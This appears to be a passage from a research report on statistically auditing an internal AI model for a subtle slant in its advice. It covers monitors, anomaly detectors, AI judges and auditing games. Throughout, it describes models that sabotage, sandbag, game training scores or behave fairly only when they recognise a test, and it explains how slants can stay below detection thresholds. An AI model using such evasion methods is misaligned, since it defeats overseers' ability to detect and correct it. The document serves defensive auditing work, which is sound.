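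In the harder version of the test, the single-session judge caught 14 of the 26 attacks and found nothing wrong with any session in the other 12. The model caught 19 when it read the selection but only 13 when it read the full log. The logs never took up more than 15% of the text the model could read at once, so nothing had been cut off. The harmless material in the full log seems to have made the evidence harder to detect.

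*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) introduces a monitor of the same name that keeps an inventory of what each user has obtained from an assistant. Experts first list the components that each kind of harmful project requires. After each session, a model reads only the assistant's output and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). It ignores the reasons users give for their requests, because those are easy to invent. Magnet combines a user's sessions with a logical OR, so a component that has appeared once stays in the inventory and repeats add nothing. It flags the user when the inventory covers a set share of the components for any one kind of project. The test used 336 scenarios that drew on simulated attacks, failed attempts and real ChatGPT conversations.

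| Test | Found by pooling | Found one conversation at a time | False alarms with pooling | False alarms without pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, 10 harmless conversations per harmful one | 81–87% of attacks | 75% | 2.4–3.1% of harmless conversations | 2.7% |
| Brown and colleagues, 100 per harmful one | 66% of attacks | 55% | 1.5% of harmless conversations | 1.5% |
| Azarafrooz, harder version, selected messages | 19 of 26 attacks | 14 of 26 | 3 of 28 harmless scenarios | 12 of 28 |
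| Isak and Dressman | 75% of attacks | 45% | About 5% of flags | About 4% of flags |

Pooling found more attacks in every test, but the evidence is uneven. Azarafrooz describes the benchmark's figures as directional only, because with 26 attacks the difference between 19 and 14 could easily be chance. That test also used only one family of models as judges. Isak and Dressman tried another pooled monitor, which kept the 20 most suspicious messages from each user's history. It found 72% of attacks, so most of Magnet's advantage over the single-session monitor came from pooling itself rather than from Magnet's particular method.

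False alarms would also be a bigger problem in real use than the table suggests. If there were 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, a stream with 272 harmful conversations would have 27,200 harmless ones, and the monitor would refuse about 400 of those. About 95% of Magnet's flags were correct on test data in which attacks were common. If half the test scenarios were attacks, Magnet falsely flagged about 3.6% of harmless users. At that rate, among 1,000 users with one attacker, it would flag about 36 innocent people and have a 75% chance of flagging the attacker.

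### What would transfer to a slanted assistant

All three systems look for a malicious user whose requests add up to a harm that an expert would recognise. At Northmere the users are innocent, and the affected conversations have the assistant in common. Keeping a record for each employee would therefore help little, since most would have only a few relevant conversations. Grouping conversations by subject is more promising. The clustering step in the monitor from Brown and colleagues could bring together several hundred conversations about interpretability and behavioural testing, including those of people who had never met.

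Northmere would have to replace the suspicion score, however. If a monitor scores slanted summaries no higher than fair ones, adding up its scores helps no more than counting its flags. Northmere could instead score direction, giving +1 to an answer that recommends behavioural testing and −1 to one that recommends interpretability. A fair assistant would average 0 and the slanted one 0.1. This difference would add up over many answers, even though no single score would show that an answer was slanted.

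The three systems also save effort by discarding repeated or unremarkable material, which would contain the evidence of a slant. Brown and colleagues remove duplicates and concentrate on the highest scores, and the selection in Azarafrooz's test favours surprising messages. Magnet records whether something has appeared, but not how often. After a week at Northmere, a Magnet-style inventory would show that the assistant had recommended both research directions, which would also be true of a fair assistant. To detect the slant, Northmere would have to count the ordinary answers favouring each direction.

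Northmere could adapt Magnet's use of a list written in advance. It can't list the components of a harmful literature summary, but it can list the decisions where a slant would do the most damage, such as how to divide the safety budget or whether a model is ready for release. It could then measure the direction of advice on those questions, though it would miss slants on everything else. An attack on a computer system has to be stopped while it is happening, but a budget takes months to settle and refusing one answer would achieve very little, so the analysis could run overnight.

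A language model is the obvious choice to judge which way each answer leans, but Betley and colleagues give a reason to check its judgement. They asked coding agents to grade answers that were all written by one model but labelled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher scores to answers labelled with the names of more capable models. Anthropic's Claude Code also preferred answers labelled with the name of an older Claude model to those labelled with the name of an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Northmere could swap the names of the two research directions in a sample of answers and check whether the grader's scores change sign, as they should.

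*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) presents a more complete test for direction. A language model reads about 30 examples of a task, such as loan applications, and suggests attributes that might affect decisions. For each attribute, the system writes two versions of many applications, one with the attribute and one without, and asks the model under test to decide on both. Pairs that receive the same decision give no evidence of direction. When the decisions differ, an unbiased model should favour each version about equally often, so a large enough imbalance is evidence of bias. The system requires stronger evidence for each attribute when it tests more of them, since otherwise some would appear to matter by chance.

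In one run with 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion, a difference of about 92 approvals. The model cited religion in only 12% of the cases where the decision changed, so a person reading its reasoning would usually have seen an ordinary discussion of debt and income.

The bias was smaller than the slant at Northmere, but the test still detected it because it compared paired versions of the same application. Northmere's real conversations aren't paired. Northmere could create pairs by replacing "interpretability" with "behavioural testing" in a request, but that can change the right answer, whereas an applicant's religion should make no difference to a loan decision. Northmere would therefore still need a separate baseline.

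### Anomaly detection and a slant present from the start

A company could train a detector on its own records and look for departures from what is normal, instead of deciding what a fair answer would be. Security teams call this anomaly detection. Google has used such a system since 2018 to look for employees who misuse their access to company data. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works.

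Facade looks at who opens what and ignores the contents of documents. One neural network represents an employee's circumstances, including their job, their managers and the colleagues they meet. Another represents a document, database table or internal website by the people who have used it before. The system scores each visit by how poorly the two representations match. Google trains it on a year of real visits, which it assumes are almost all innocent, and on artificial abnormal visits, made by combining one employee's visit with another employee's circumstances.

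Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, this training ranks visits by a quantity called lift, P(*a*, *c*) / (P(*a*)P(*c*)), where *a* is the action and *c* is the employee's context. Suppose interpretability researchers are 2% of Northmere's staff but make 60% of the visits to a folder of interpretability results. Their lift is 0.60 / 0.02 = 30. For payroll staff it would be close to zero, so a visit from one of them would look suspicious. A rare action doesn't look suspicious if it suits the person doing it.

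For the test, 15 Google employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. Google has more than 100,000 full-time staff, yet security analysts who investigated only ten people a day would have found three or four of the 15. That is a good result for so little work, though most of the 15 would still have gone undetected.

Some of the features that make Facade practical would hide a slant. It discards a suspicious visit if several people with similar colleagues did something similar at about the same time, because they probably shared a business reason. Kantchelian and colleagues justify this by arguing that compromising several employees is much harder than compromising one. That doesn't hold for an internal assistant, which can influence a whole department as easily as one person. Facade also ignores anything that more than 2,000 people use in a day, which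 on a busy day could include Northmere's assistant. It can't detect harmful actions that look like a person's everyday work, and its method of describing employees by their colleagues doesn't apply to AI agents.

A detector trained on the assistant's advice instead of visits to documents would have a more serious problem, because its training data could contain the slant it is meant to detect. If the assistant has recommended behavioural testing 55 times in 100 since its first day, the detector learns that 55 is normal and raises no alarm when the next month's figure is also 55. If Northmere then repaired the assistant and the figure fell to 50, the detector would flag the fair answers.

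Contaminating a small fraction of Facade's training data was enough to spoil the detector. Kantchelian and colleagues copied the records of the simulated attacks into the training data, labelled as normal. With up to four copies of each, Facade could still find attack events when analysts checked one event in 100,000. With 256 copies, roughly 250,000 records among about ten billion (0.0025%), or more, it did worse than choosing at random. At Northmere, all of the assistant's records would be contaminated.

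Anomaly detection is better suited to a slant that starts suddenly. If an employee changed the assistant's instructions in June, or a new version of the model had a different slant, a detector trained on earlier data might flag the change. A slant that grew by one point a month could still go undetected if Northmere retrained the detector every month, because each retraining would make the previous month's shift part of the baseline. Northmere could avoid this by keeping an old detector as a fixed reference. At Google, a version of Facade trained on data that ended a year before the attacks did about as well as newer versions in the range where analysts would use it. Research advice goes out of date faster than access patterns, though, and a strong new paper on behavioural testing could change the assistant's advice in June as abruptly as new instructions would.

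## How to audit an internal assistant statistically

A detector trained on an assistant's own history treats a slant that was always there as normal. An audit can avoid this by comparing the assistant's answers with a baseline from another source. Finding a trustworthy baseline is harder than the calculation, which is standard and is the same whether the slant is deliberate or an accident of training.

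### How many answers an audit needs

Northmere's assistant recommends behavioural testing in 55 conversations out of 100, but a model could recommend it less often to avoid detection. Suppose such a model recommends it 52% of the time, and a fair assistant would do so exactly 50% of the time.

An answer in favour of behavioural testing is then 0.52 / 0.50 = 1.04 times as likely with the slant as without it, so it raises the odds that the assistant is slanted by 4%. An answer in favour of interpretability lowers them by 4%, because 0.48 / 0.50 = 0.96. If the answers are independent, these factors multiply, so although one answer is very weak evidence, 6,600 answers split 52 to 48 raise the odds nearly 200-fold.

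To plan an audit, Northmere has to choose two error rates. Say it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm about a fair assistant, counting apparent slants in either direction, and wants 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a slant of this size. The number of independent answers it needs is

*n* = [*z*₁√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

where *p*₀ is the baseline and *p*₁ the slanted rate. The error rates determine the other two numbers: *z*₁ is 1.960 for a two-sided 5% test and *z*₂ is 1.282 for 90% power. This gives (1.960 × 0.5 + 1.282 × 0.4996)² / 0.02², or about 6,600 answers. With 80% power it would be about 4,900. Because the formula divides by the square of the slant, a slant half as large takes four times as many answers.

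One employee's conversations tend to resemble each other, so the correction for correlated votes applies here too. If each employee contributes *m* conversations with an average correlation of ρ, the audit needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many conversations as it would if they were independent. For 20 conversations each and a correlation of 0.05, that factor is 1.95, which raises the total to about 12,800 conversations from 640 people. Sampling more employees helps more than sampling more conversations from each, since at this correlation any number of conversations with one employee gives no more information than 1/ρ = 20 independent ones.

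Auditors who write their own questions have the same problem. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asked most questions in six wordings but counted each question as one independent observation. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) had about two billion data points, enough to make almost any difference look significant, so it averaged the scores for each person or organisation named in its prompts before running any statistical tests.

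Northmere also doesn't know which topic to examine. If it tested 500 topics at the 5% level, a perfectly fair assistant would set off about 25 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, which leaves 0.01% for each topic and raises *z*₁ to 3.891. The audit then needs (3.891 × 0.5 + 1.282 × 0.4996)² / 0.02² ≈ 16,700 independent answers per topic, or about 32,600 after multiplying by 1.95.

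| What the audit allows for | Answers needed to detect 52% | Answers needed to detect 55% |
|---|---|---|
| One topic, independent answers | 6,600 | 1,050 |
| One topic, 20 conversations per employee | 12,800 | 2,040 |
| Each of 500 topics, 20 conversations per employee | 32,600 | 5,200 |

To detect the smaller slant on any of 500 topics, Northmere would need 16 million relevant conversations, or more than 5,000 from every employee. It could reduce the number by choosing ten important topics in advance, each of which would need about 20,400 conversations. It could also tolerate some false alarms, as long as they made up only a small share of the topics it flagged. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits that share by ranking the topics by *p*-value, the probability that a fair assistant would give a result at least as extreme. It finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest *p*-value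 is at most 0.05 × *k*/500, and flags the first *k* topics. If ten topics qualified, the cut-off would be 0.001 instead of 0.0001, and each topic would need about 25,500 conversations, but the procedure barely reduces the number needed when only one topic is slanted.

Few topics will produce that many staff conversations, so auditors would have to ask the assistant most of the questions themselves. This is easy, but the audit then measures how the assistant responds to auditors' questions rather than to staff's.

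Auditors who find no slant should report how large a slant they could have missed. With 12,800 correlated answers, the margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points, so a measured rate of 50.3% would be compatible with a true rate of 51.5%. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) recommends setting the smallest effect of interest before an audit, and describing a null result from too small a sample as underpowered.

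### Matched prompts as a baseline

All these figures assume that a fair assistant would favour behavioural testing exactly half the time. If the true rate were 51%, an audit of 6,600 independent answers would wrongly flag a fair assistant as biased 37% of the time. With four times as many answers, it would do so 90% of the time, because a larger sample reduces random error but doesn't correct the baseline.

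Matched prompts with swapped names can supply a baseline for fair behaviour. Northmere could describe two invented research programmes in detail, with their costs, results and failed replications, and ask the assistant which deserves more money. One version of the prompt calls the first programme interpretability and the second behavioural testing, and the other version swaps the names. Whichever programme is better, a fair assistant should be just as likely to choose it under either name.

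As with the paired loan applications, the only informative pairs are those in which the swap changes which programme the assistant picks. Let *b* be the share of pairs in which it picks behavioural testing both times, and *c* the share in which it picks interpretability both times. A slant of 52% makes *b* − *c* equal to 0.04. If 14% of pairs follow a name, the number of pairs needed is

[1.960√0.14 + 1.282√(0.14 − 0.04²)]² / 0.04² ≈ 920

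That is about 1,830 answers instead of 6,600, because pairing removes most of the variation between questions.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design to test whether 24 language models favour some countries when users ask for help in gaining power or taking it from others. The researchers swapped the nationalities of the user and the person or group affected, and counted refusals. Average refusal rates for the American and Chinese sides differed by at most 1.7 percentage points for any type of request. For the prompts where the swap changed the verdict, the researchers calculated (*b* − *c*)/(*b* + *c*), where *b* and *c* are the numbers of changes in each direction. This figure ranges from −1 to 1, and on requests that would shift power, its typical size was 0.14 above what chance would produce. It was no larger than chance when they swapped two neutral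 countries, or when the request shifted no power. These controls show that the method doesn't find bias everywhere.

Even with matched prompts, a change in wording can look like an effect of the attribute being tested. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions and found that a model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. It did so 14.1% of the time when they only reworded a sentence, so most of the apparent sensitivity to gender was sensitivity to wording. When they applied this comparison to an earlier study of medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The method can still detect real effects, since it found a clear gender bias in a task about guessing people's occupations. Northmere should therefore include reworded prompts as a control and look at the direction of the changes as well as their number.

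The order in which options are listed can affect how a model ranks them. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five models job applications, loan applications and medical cases that differed in the person's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. But when models ranked several candidates, being listed first gave a candidate an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest racial effect in the rankings. Northmere should list each option first equally often.

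Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models recognise obvious audits. The models always gave equal rankings to applications that were identical except for the names. When asked what the request was for, they identified it as a bias test 89% of the time, but only 2% of the time when the applications also varied in quality. A misaligned model could behave fairly whenever it recognised a test, so Northmere's prompts should look like the messy requests that staff send.

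Swapping the programmes' names can change the right answer even when the programmes are invented. If behavioural testing does give quicker results, an assistant has some reason to believe a claim of quick results more readily when the programme is called behavioural testing.

### Other models, experts and random assignment

Developers often compare a model with its predecessors or rivals. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested the company's models with about 500 questions on 100 topics and reported that GPT-5 had about 30% less political bias than earlier models. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts that approached a topic from opposing political sides. A grader checked whether the two answers had similar depth and evidence, so three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would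 score badly. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%.

Anthropic's criteria suit literature summaries quite well, since they cover emphasis as well as conclusions. But an auditor can't tell from a score of 95% whether the remaining 5% all lean the same way, which is what matters for detecting a slant.

Comparing two models also takes more data, because both rates are uncertain. For equal samples, the number of answers from each model is

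*n* = [*z*₁√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + *z*₂√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

where *p̄* is the average of the two rates. This comes to about 13,100 answers from each. An older version or a rival's model may also share the slant. If the two disagree, Northmere still has to work out which one is slanted, or whether the newer one has simply read a newer paper.

Kaplan recommends running a null test before trusting such a comparison, in which two samples from the same unchanged model should show no difference. Northmere should also test every setting its staff use, because harm can appear in one setting and not another. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model could reason before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With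 reasoning switched off, its answers grew steadily worse as the harmful share rose.

Experts could also judge what a fair answer would be. They can weigh the quality of evidence, but they disagree, some have careers invested in one side, and many will have used the assistant. There are also too few of them to estimate a percentage precisely. A vote by 30 independent experts has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, and reducing it to two points would take 2,400 experts. Experts are more useful for examining particular answers, such as judging whether omitting a paper from a summary was justified.

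Random assignment measures the slant's effect on people directly. Northmere could give half its staff the usual assistant and half a different one, then compare their decisions. With 1,500 people in each group making one choice each, the trial would have 90% power to detect a difference of about six percentage points, far more than the two points in the voting model. If each person made 20 comparable choices, with a correlation of 0.05 between them, about 1,280 people per group would be enough to detect two points. But few employees make 20 separate choices about one research direction. Colleagues would also discuss what they had read, making the groups more alike. Assigning whole departments would reduce this mixing but leave fewer independent units. The trial would also miss any slant the two assistants shared.

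### Measuring what staff believe

Since an assistant may also change what people remember having thought, Northmere has to record beliefs before exposure and measure them again later.

A useful question would ask employees to divide 100 points of funding between the two research directions. If σ is the standard deviation of the answers, *r* the correlation between a person's two answers and Δ the difference in average change between two randomly assigned groups, each group needs

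*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × 2σ²(1 − *r*) / Δ²

With illustrative values of 25 for σ, 0.7 for *r* and 2 for Δ, this comes to about 1,970 people. A single survey after exposure would need about 3,280. Northmere could detect a difference of 2.3 points on this scale if all its staff answered both surveys, or 3.2 points if half did. Further rounds would improve the estimate and might show whether a shift persists.

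The survey could include predictions that can be checked later, such as the chance that a particular interpretability method will find a planted flaw by June. If users of one assistant become more confident and more accurate, they have probably learned something, but if they become less accurate in a consistent direction, it is more plausible that the assistant is slanting their views. People who answer the same questions every quarter may start to think harder about them, so it would be better to survey some employees only once and compare their answers with those of the regular participants.

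### Tests that accumulate evidence

Northmere would want to know about a slant as soon as the evidence was strong enough, but it can't repeat an ordinary test every month, because the chance of a false alarm grows with each repeat. If a fair assistant is tested ten times at the 5% level as the data build up, it has about a 19% chance of failing at least once.

The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) lets Northmere check the results after each answer. Each answer that favours behavioural testing adds ln(1.04) = 0.0392 to a running total that starts at zero, and each answer that favours interpretability subtracts 0.0408. With a 5% false alarm rate and 90% power, Northmere would conclude that the assistant was slanted if the total reached ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89, and that it was fair if the total fell to ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25. Otherwise it would collect another answer.

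A slanted assistant raises the total by 0.0008 per answer on average, so the test takes about (0.9 × 2.89 − 0.1 × 2.25) / 0.0008 = 2,970 answers. The test takes about 2,490 answers if the assistant is fair. A one-sided fixed test in the same direction needs 5,350, although an SPRT can by chance run longer than that. Northmere could keep a second total to look for a slant towards interpretability.

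An SPRT ends once it has cleared the assistant, which is a problem when a new version may arrive next month. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart keeps running. It adds the same scores but resets any negative total to zero, so a long fair period can't hide a later slant.

Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, describe a version for regular batches of data. It converts each batch into a *z*-score, the number of standard deviations from the baseline, and updates the total by

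*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + δ(*z*ₜ − δ/2))

where δ is the shift to detect. If Northmere collected 1,000 independent answers a month, a slant of two points would be a shift of 0.02√1000 / 0.5 = 1.26 standard deviations. With an alarm threshold of 5, one of the defaults that Spiegelhalter and colleagues mention, a standard approximation gives an average delay of about seven months. A fair assistant would cause a false alarm about once in 800 months. But with 500 such charts, Northmere would get seven or eight false alarms a year.

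### The Shipman analyses

Statisticians have used these methods to look for harm in records that seemed unremarkable one at a time. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered more than 200 patients, mostly older women, before his arrest in 1998. The death of an elderly patient at home rarely looks suspicious, but Shipman's patients died more often than expected.

*Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes a review for the government that compared the death certificates Shipman had signed with those signed by other local doctors. The review estimated 224 excess deaths among people aged 65 or over, and a public inquiry later confirmed almost exactly that number of victims in this age group. Comparison with a good baseline had revealed the scale of the killing without anyone having to judge individual deaths.

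*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) found that such a test could have raised an alarm about the family doctor Harold Shipman in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the source of the data and which doctors he was compared with. By the end of 1985, Shipman had killed about 64 of an eventual 260 confirmed or probable victims. Even the 1985 alarm was only theoretical, because nobody was collecting death rates for individual family doctors.

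Researchers at Imperial College London then tested CUSUM charts on records of 1,009 family doctors from 1993 to 1999. According to *Following Shipman* (2003), Shipman and 32 other doctors crossed a threshold designed to detect a rise of two standard deviations. Spiegelhalter and Best report that Shipman and 11 others set off the alarm in a version that looked for a larger rise. Those 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their figures. Shipman's signal in that analysis came about 18 months before anyone raised concerns, according to evidence given to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later investigation into the deaths of babies at an English hospital.

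If the same rates applied to all 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales, the two versions would flag about 860 and 290 innocent doctors respectively. Shipman wasn't the most extreme case in the pilot. Death rates varied more than 30-fold between doctors after adjustment for patients' ages, and the records contained little else about how ill the patients had been.

Shipman's effect was also large. Thomas's *Could maths have caught Shipman?* puts his excess deaths at about ten a year in the early 1990s, or 1.7 standard deviations, rising to nearly 40, or 6.6 standard deviations, by 1998. A two-point slant at Northmere would produce a monthly shift smaller than either. Northmere also lacks the comparison that exposed Shipman, because it has only one assistant, whereas the researchers could compare him with a thousand other doctors. Comparing teams might reveal that the assistant favoured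 behavioural testing more with one team than with another, but it would not reveal a slant that affected every team equally.

The regulator of English hospitals later adopted a similar system, which ran as many as 200,000 CUSUM charts for different hospitals and groups of patients and produced about 30 alerts a quarter. Staff first checked for faulty records and differences between patients. In the year to July 2008, they took up 42 of 85 alerts with the hospitals concerned. Northmere could likewise check first whether a new paper or a change in what staff were asking explained an alarm. Falsely accusing an assistant doesn't harm anyone the way falsely accusing a doctor would, unless investigators then suspect the employees who can edit its instructions.

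### An AI judge that shares the slant

People can't label tens of thousands of answers, so an audit will probably rely on another AI model as a judge.

Random mistakes by the judge make a slant look smaller. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the relationship. Let *q*₁ be the share of answers favouring behavioural testing that the judge labels correctly, *q*₀ the same share for interpretability, and θ the true rate. The judge will report, on average,

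*p* = (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)θ + (1 − *q*₀)

If the judge classifies 90% of the answers on each side correctly, a true rate of 52% is measured as 51.6%, and the audit needs about 10,300 independent answers instead of 6,600.

A judge that shares the slant is more dangerous. Suppose it mistakes some mildly slanted answers for recommendations of interpretability, so that it correctly labels 88% of the answers favouring behavioural testing and 92% of those favouring interpretability. It would then report a rate of 49.6% for the slanted assistant, and collecting more answers would never reveal the slant.

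Lee and colleagues correct the result by rearranging the formula to θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1). Here this recovers 0.416 / 0.80 = 52%. But Northmere has to estimate the judge's accuracy from human-labelled answers, which adds uncertainty. By the variance formula Lee and colleagues use, keeping this added error within one percentage point would take about 5,500 labels, split evenly between the two sides. The labellers would also have to be free of the slant.

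Several tests give reason to expect shared biases. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from their own provider, because they accepted errors they would have made themselves. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to other models in their own family. In 20 of 24 tests in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models gave higher ratings to job candidates or software associated with their own apparent identity.

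Agreement between judges doesn't rule this out. In Anthropic's political audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on even-handedness in 92% of cases and with Claude Opus 4.1 in 94%, while human graders agreed 85% of the time. This is good evidence that the scoring is consistent, but *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that agreement between related models isn't independent verification.

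Northmere could replace the names of the two research directions with neutral labels before the judge reads an answer, though technical details would often reveal which direction is which. When comparing an assistant before and after an update, Northmere should use the same judge for both versions. Kaplan argues that the judge's constant biases then cancel out, unless the change falls entirely within its blind spots. The comparison doesn't help detect a slant that was present before the update.

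### Slants limited to a few topics or people

An average over everything the assistant does can hide a large slant in one area. Suppose the assistant recommends one side 70% of the time on a single topic and is fair on 499 others of equal size. The overall rate moves by only 0.04 percentage points, and detecting that would take about 16 million independent answers. Within the slanted topic, about 310 conversations would be enough, even after correcting for 500 tests and for repeated conversations with the same employees. Similarly, in a preliminary experiment by Kaplan, an overall score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't change although two of them had clearly shifted.

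Northmere could find topics that nobody thought to list by adapting a method from *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026). A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from two versions of a model and proposes a difference between the versions. A separate test then checks for that difference in answers that weren't used to propose it, because a search through enough answers can find a pattern by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits false discoveries.

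The assistant might also slant its answers only for a few influential people. To check for this, auditors could send identical requests that appear to come from a new engineer and from the head of the safety department. Martorell and colleagues used the same approach to compare human users with AI agents, and found that models refused agents more often for every type of request. A company that tests its assistant only through an auditor's account would miss these differences.

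Even a clear statistical result doesn't establish intent, but changing the stakes may provide a clue. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned that a good cause would receive a donation if the estimate was above a certain number or, in another version, below it. Most models' estimates shifted towards the donation. Northmere could ask its assistant to compare the same research directions twice, once for a student newsletter and once for next year's safety budget. If the slant appeared only in the budget comparison, that would be some evidence of an aim, because an accident of training would be more likely to affect both. However, an assistant might legitimately give more cautious advice when money was involved.

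### Answers that are rightly one-sided

A fair assistant's recommendations should follow the evidence, even when that means favouring one option. If 90% of well-informed advisers would recommend behavioural testing for a particular problem, an audit with a 50% baseline would wrongly flag an assistant that recommended it equally often. Forcing the assistant back to 50% would slant it against behavioural testing.

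Medical monitoring handles this by giving each patient their own expected risk. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, gives a formula that Northmere could apply to individual questions. Let *p* be the probability that a fair assistant would recommend behavioural testing on a given question, and *R* the factor by which a slant multiplies the odds. A recommendation for behavioural testing then scores ln[*R* / (1 − *p* + *Rp*)], and any other answer scores ln[1 / (1 − *p* + *Rp*)]. For a slant from 50% to 52%, *p* is 0.5 and *R* is 1.083, which gives the same scores as before, 0.0392 and −0.0408. With the same *R* but a *p* of 0.9, a recommendation for behavioural testing adds only 0.008, while any other answer subtracts 0.072.

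Hospital monitoring is designed to detect much larger effects. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* tested an SPRT on 23,020 heart operations, set to signal when the odds of death had at least doubled. At Northmere, the odds would rise by about 8%, so small errors in *p* could easily outweigh the slant.

Auditors can avoid estimating *p* for real questions by varying the evidence in invented ones. They could start with a case that strongly favours interpretability, then add good results for behavioural testing until the assistant changes its recommendation, and then repeat this with the roles reversed. An assistant that needs three good results to switch to behavioural testing but five to switch to interpretability has a slant, and auditors can find it without knowing which research direction is actually better. The hard part is writing equally strong results for two very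 different kinds of research.

Audits that judge real answers one at a time have the opposite weakness. OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics. A grader that judges each answer separately would also probably pass Northmere's literature summary.

### Privacy of staff conversations

Employees ask an internal assistant about health problems, difficult managers and whether to report misconduct. An audit that let managers read those conversations would be harmful in itself. Staff would also soon stop using the assistant for anything sensitive, leaving the auditors with a poor sample of conversations.

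The calculations need very little of this material. For each relevant conversation, Northmere could keep the topic, the direction of the advice, the month and a code that replaces the employee's name. The company needs the code to account for repeated conversations with the same person. Belief surveys also need a code, to link each person's answers over time. People outside the company's management could hold the key that matches codes to names. The company could also publish only totals for large groups and agree not to use the records to assess anyone's performance.

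Software could protect employees further by reversing the direction of each record with a probability of 25% before it left their computer. Nobody could then be sure what advice any particular employee had received, but the slant would still show in the average. The reversals would have the same effect as using a judge with 75% accuracy on both sides. They would halve the apparent slant, which would raise the number of independent answers needed from 6,600 to about 26,300.

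Matched prompts written by auditors don't require any staff conversations, so Northmere could use them first and ask for staff records only on topics where the prompts had shown a difference. But a model that could recognise the auditors' prompts might never show a difference, so Northmere would still need to check a random sample of real conversations on its most important topics.

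## Testing detectors by planting a known slant

An audit that finds no slant is reassuring only if it would probably have found one if there were one. Suppose Northmere starts with a 10% suspicion that its assistant slants its advice on some topic, and its detector raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If the detector catches nine slants in ten, a clean result lowers the suspicion to about 1%. If it catches only one in ten, a clean result lowers the suspicion only to about 9.5%.

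Power calculations predict how often a detector should succeed if the logs are complete, the judge is accurate and the baseline is right. Real searches often fail for more mundane reasons than low statistical power. When Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts for intrusions by its models, the scan missed a set of transcripts in which the company later found a fourth incident. Northmere could look for gaps like this by planting a known slant in its assistant and checking whether the detector reports it.

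### Audits of models with planted flaws

Researchers already test audits this way on single models. They train a model to have a known flaw, which makes it a "model organism", and give it to auditors who don't know what the flaw is. In a 2025 Anthropic exercise, the flaw was a hidden objective to game the scoring used in training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found it. As of April 2026, this was the only major exercise in which Anthropic had worked extensively to make the flaw hard to find.

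Anthropic then automated the auditing. Its agent examined ten models that had been instructed to behave oddly and identified the behaviour in seven, without human help. One of the three misses was passive sandbagging on research, which an auditor could mistake for a lack of ability. That miss is more relevant to Northmere than the seven successes, because a slant can also pass for ordinary work.

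Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, but didn't train them to hide it. They mixed these with two benign models. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher had two hours to study the results. The researcher identified all five models correctly and was more than 97% confident about each saboteur.

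The agent alone exposed only one of the three. It nearly always mentioned the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but averaging hid the evidence, probably because all five models also misbehaved erratically in other ways. A slant poses the opposite problem because the evidence exists only in the average. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that catching subtle sandbagging might require this kind of statistical comparison, and that they hadn't seen their auditing agents do it effectively.

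In the exercise that Anthropic reported in April 2026, the audit failed because the planted model put flaws into code only under conditions that the audit didn't recreate. Anthropic's monitoring did detect the harmful behaviour, which is a good argument for using both methods, at least against flaws that a monitor can recognise in a transcript.

The worst result comes from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. A red team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. The other three were benign but had distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They had missed one of the underperforming models and flagged all three benign ones. With another 80 hours and permission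 to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

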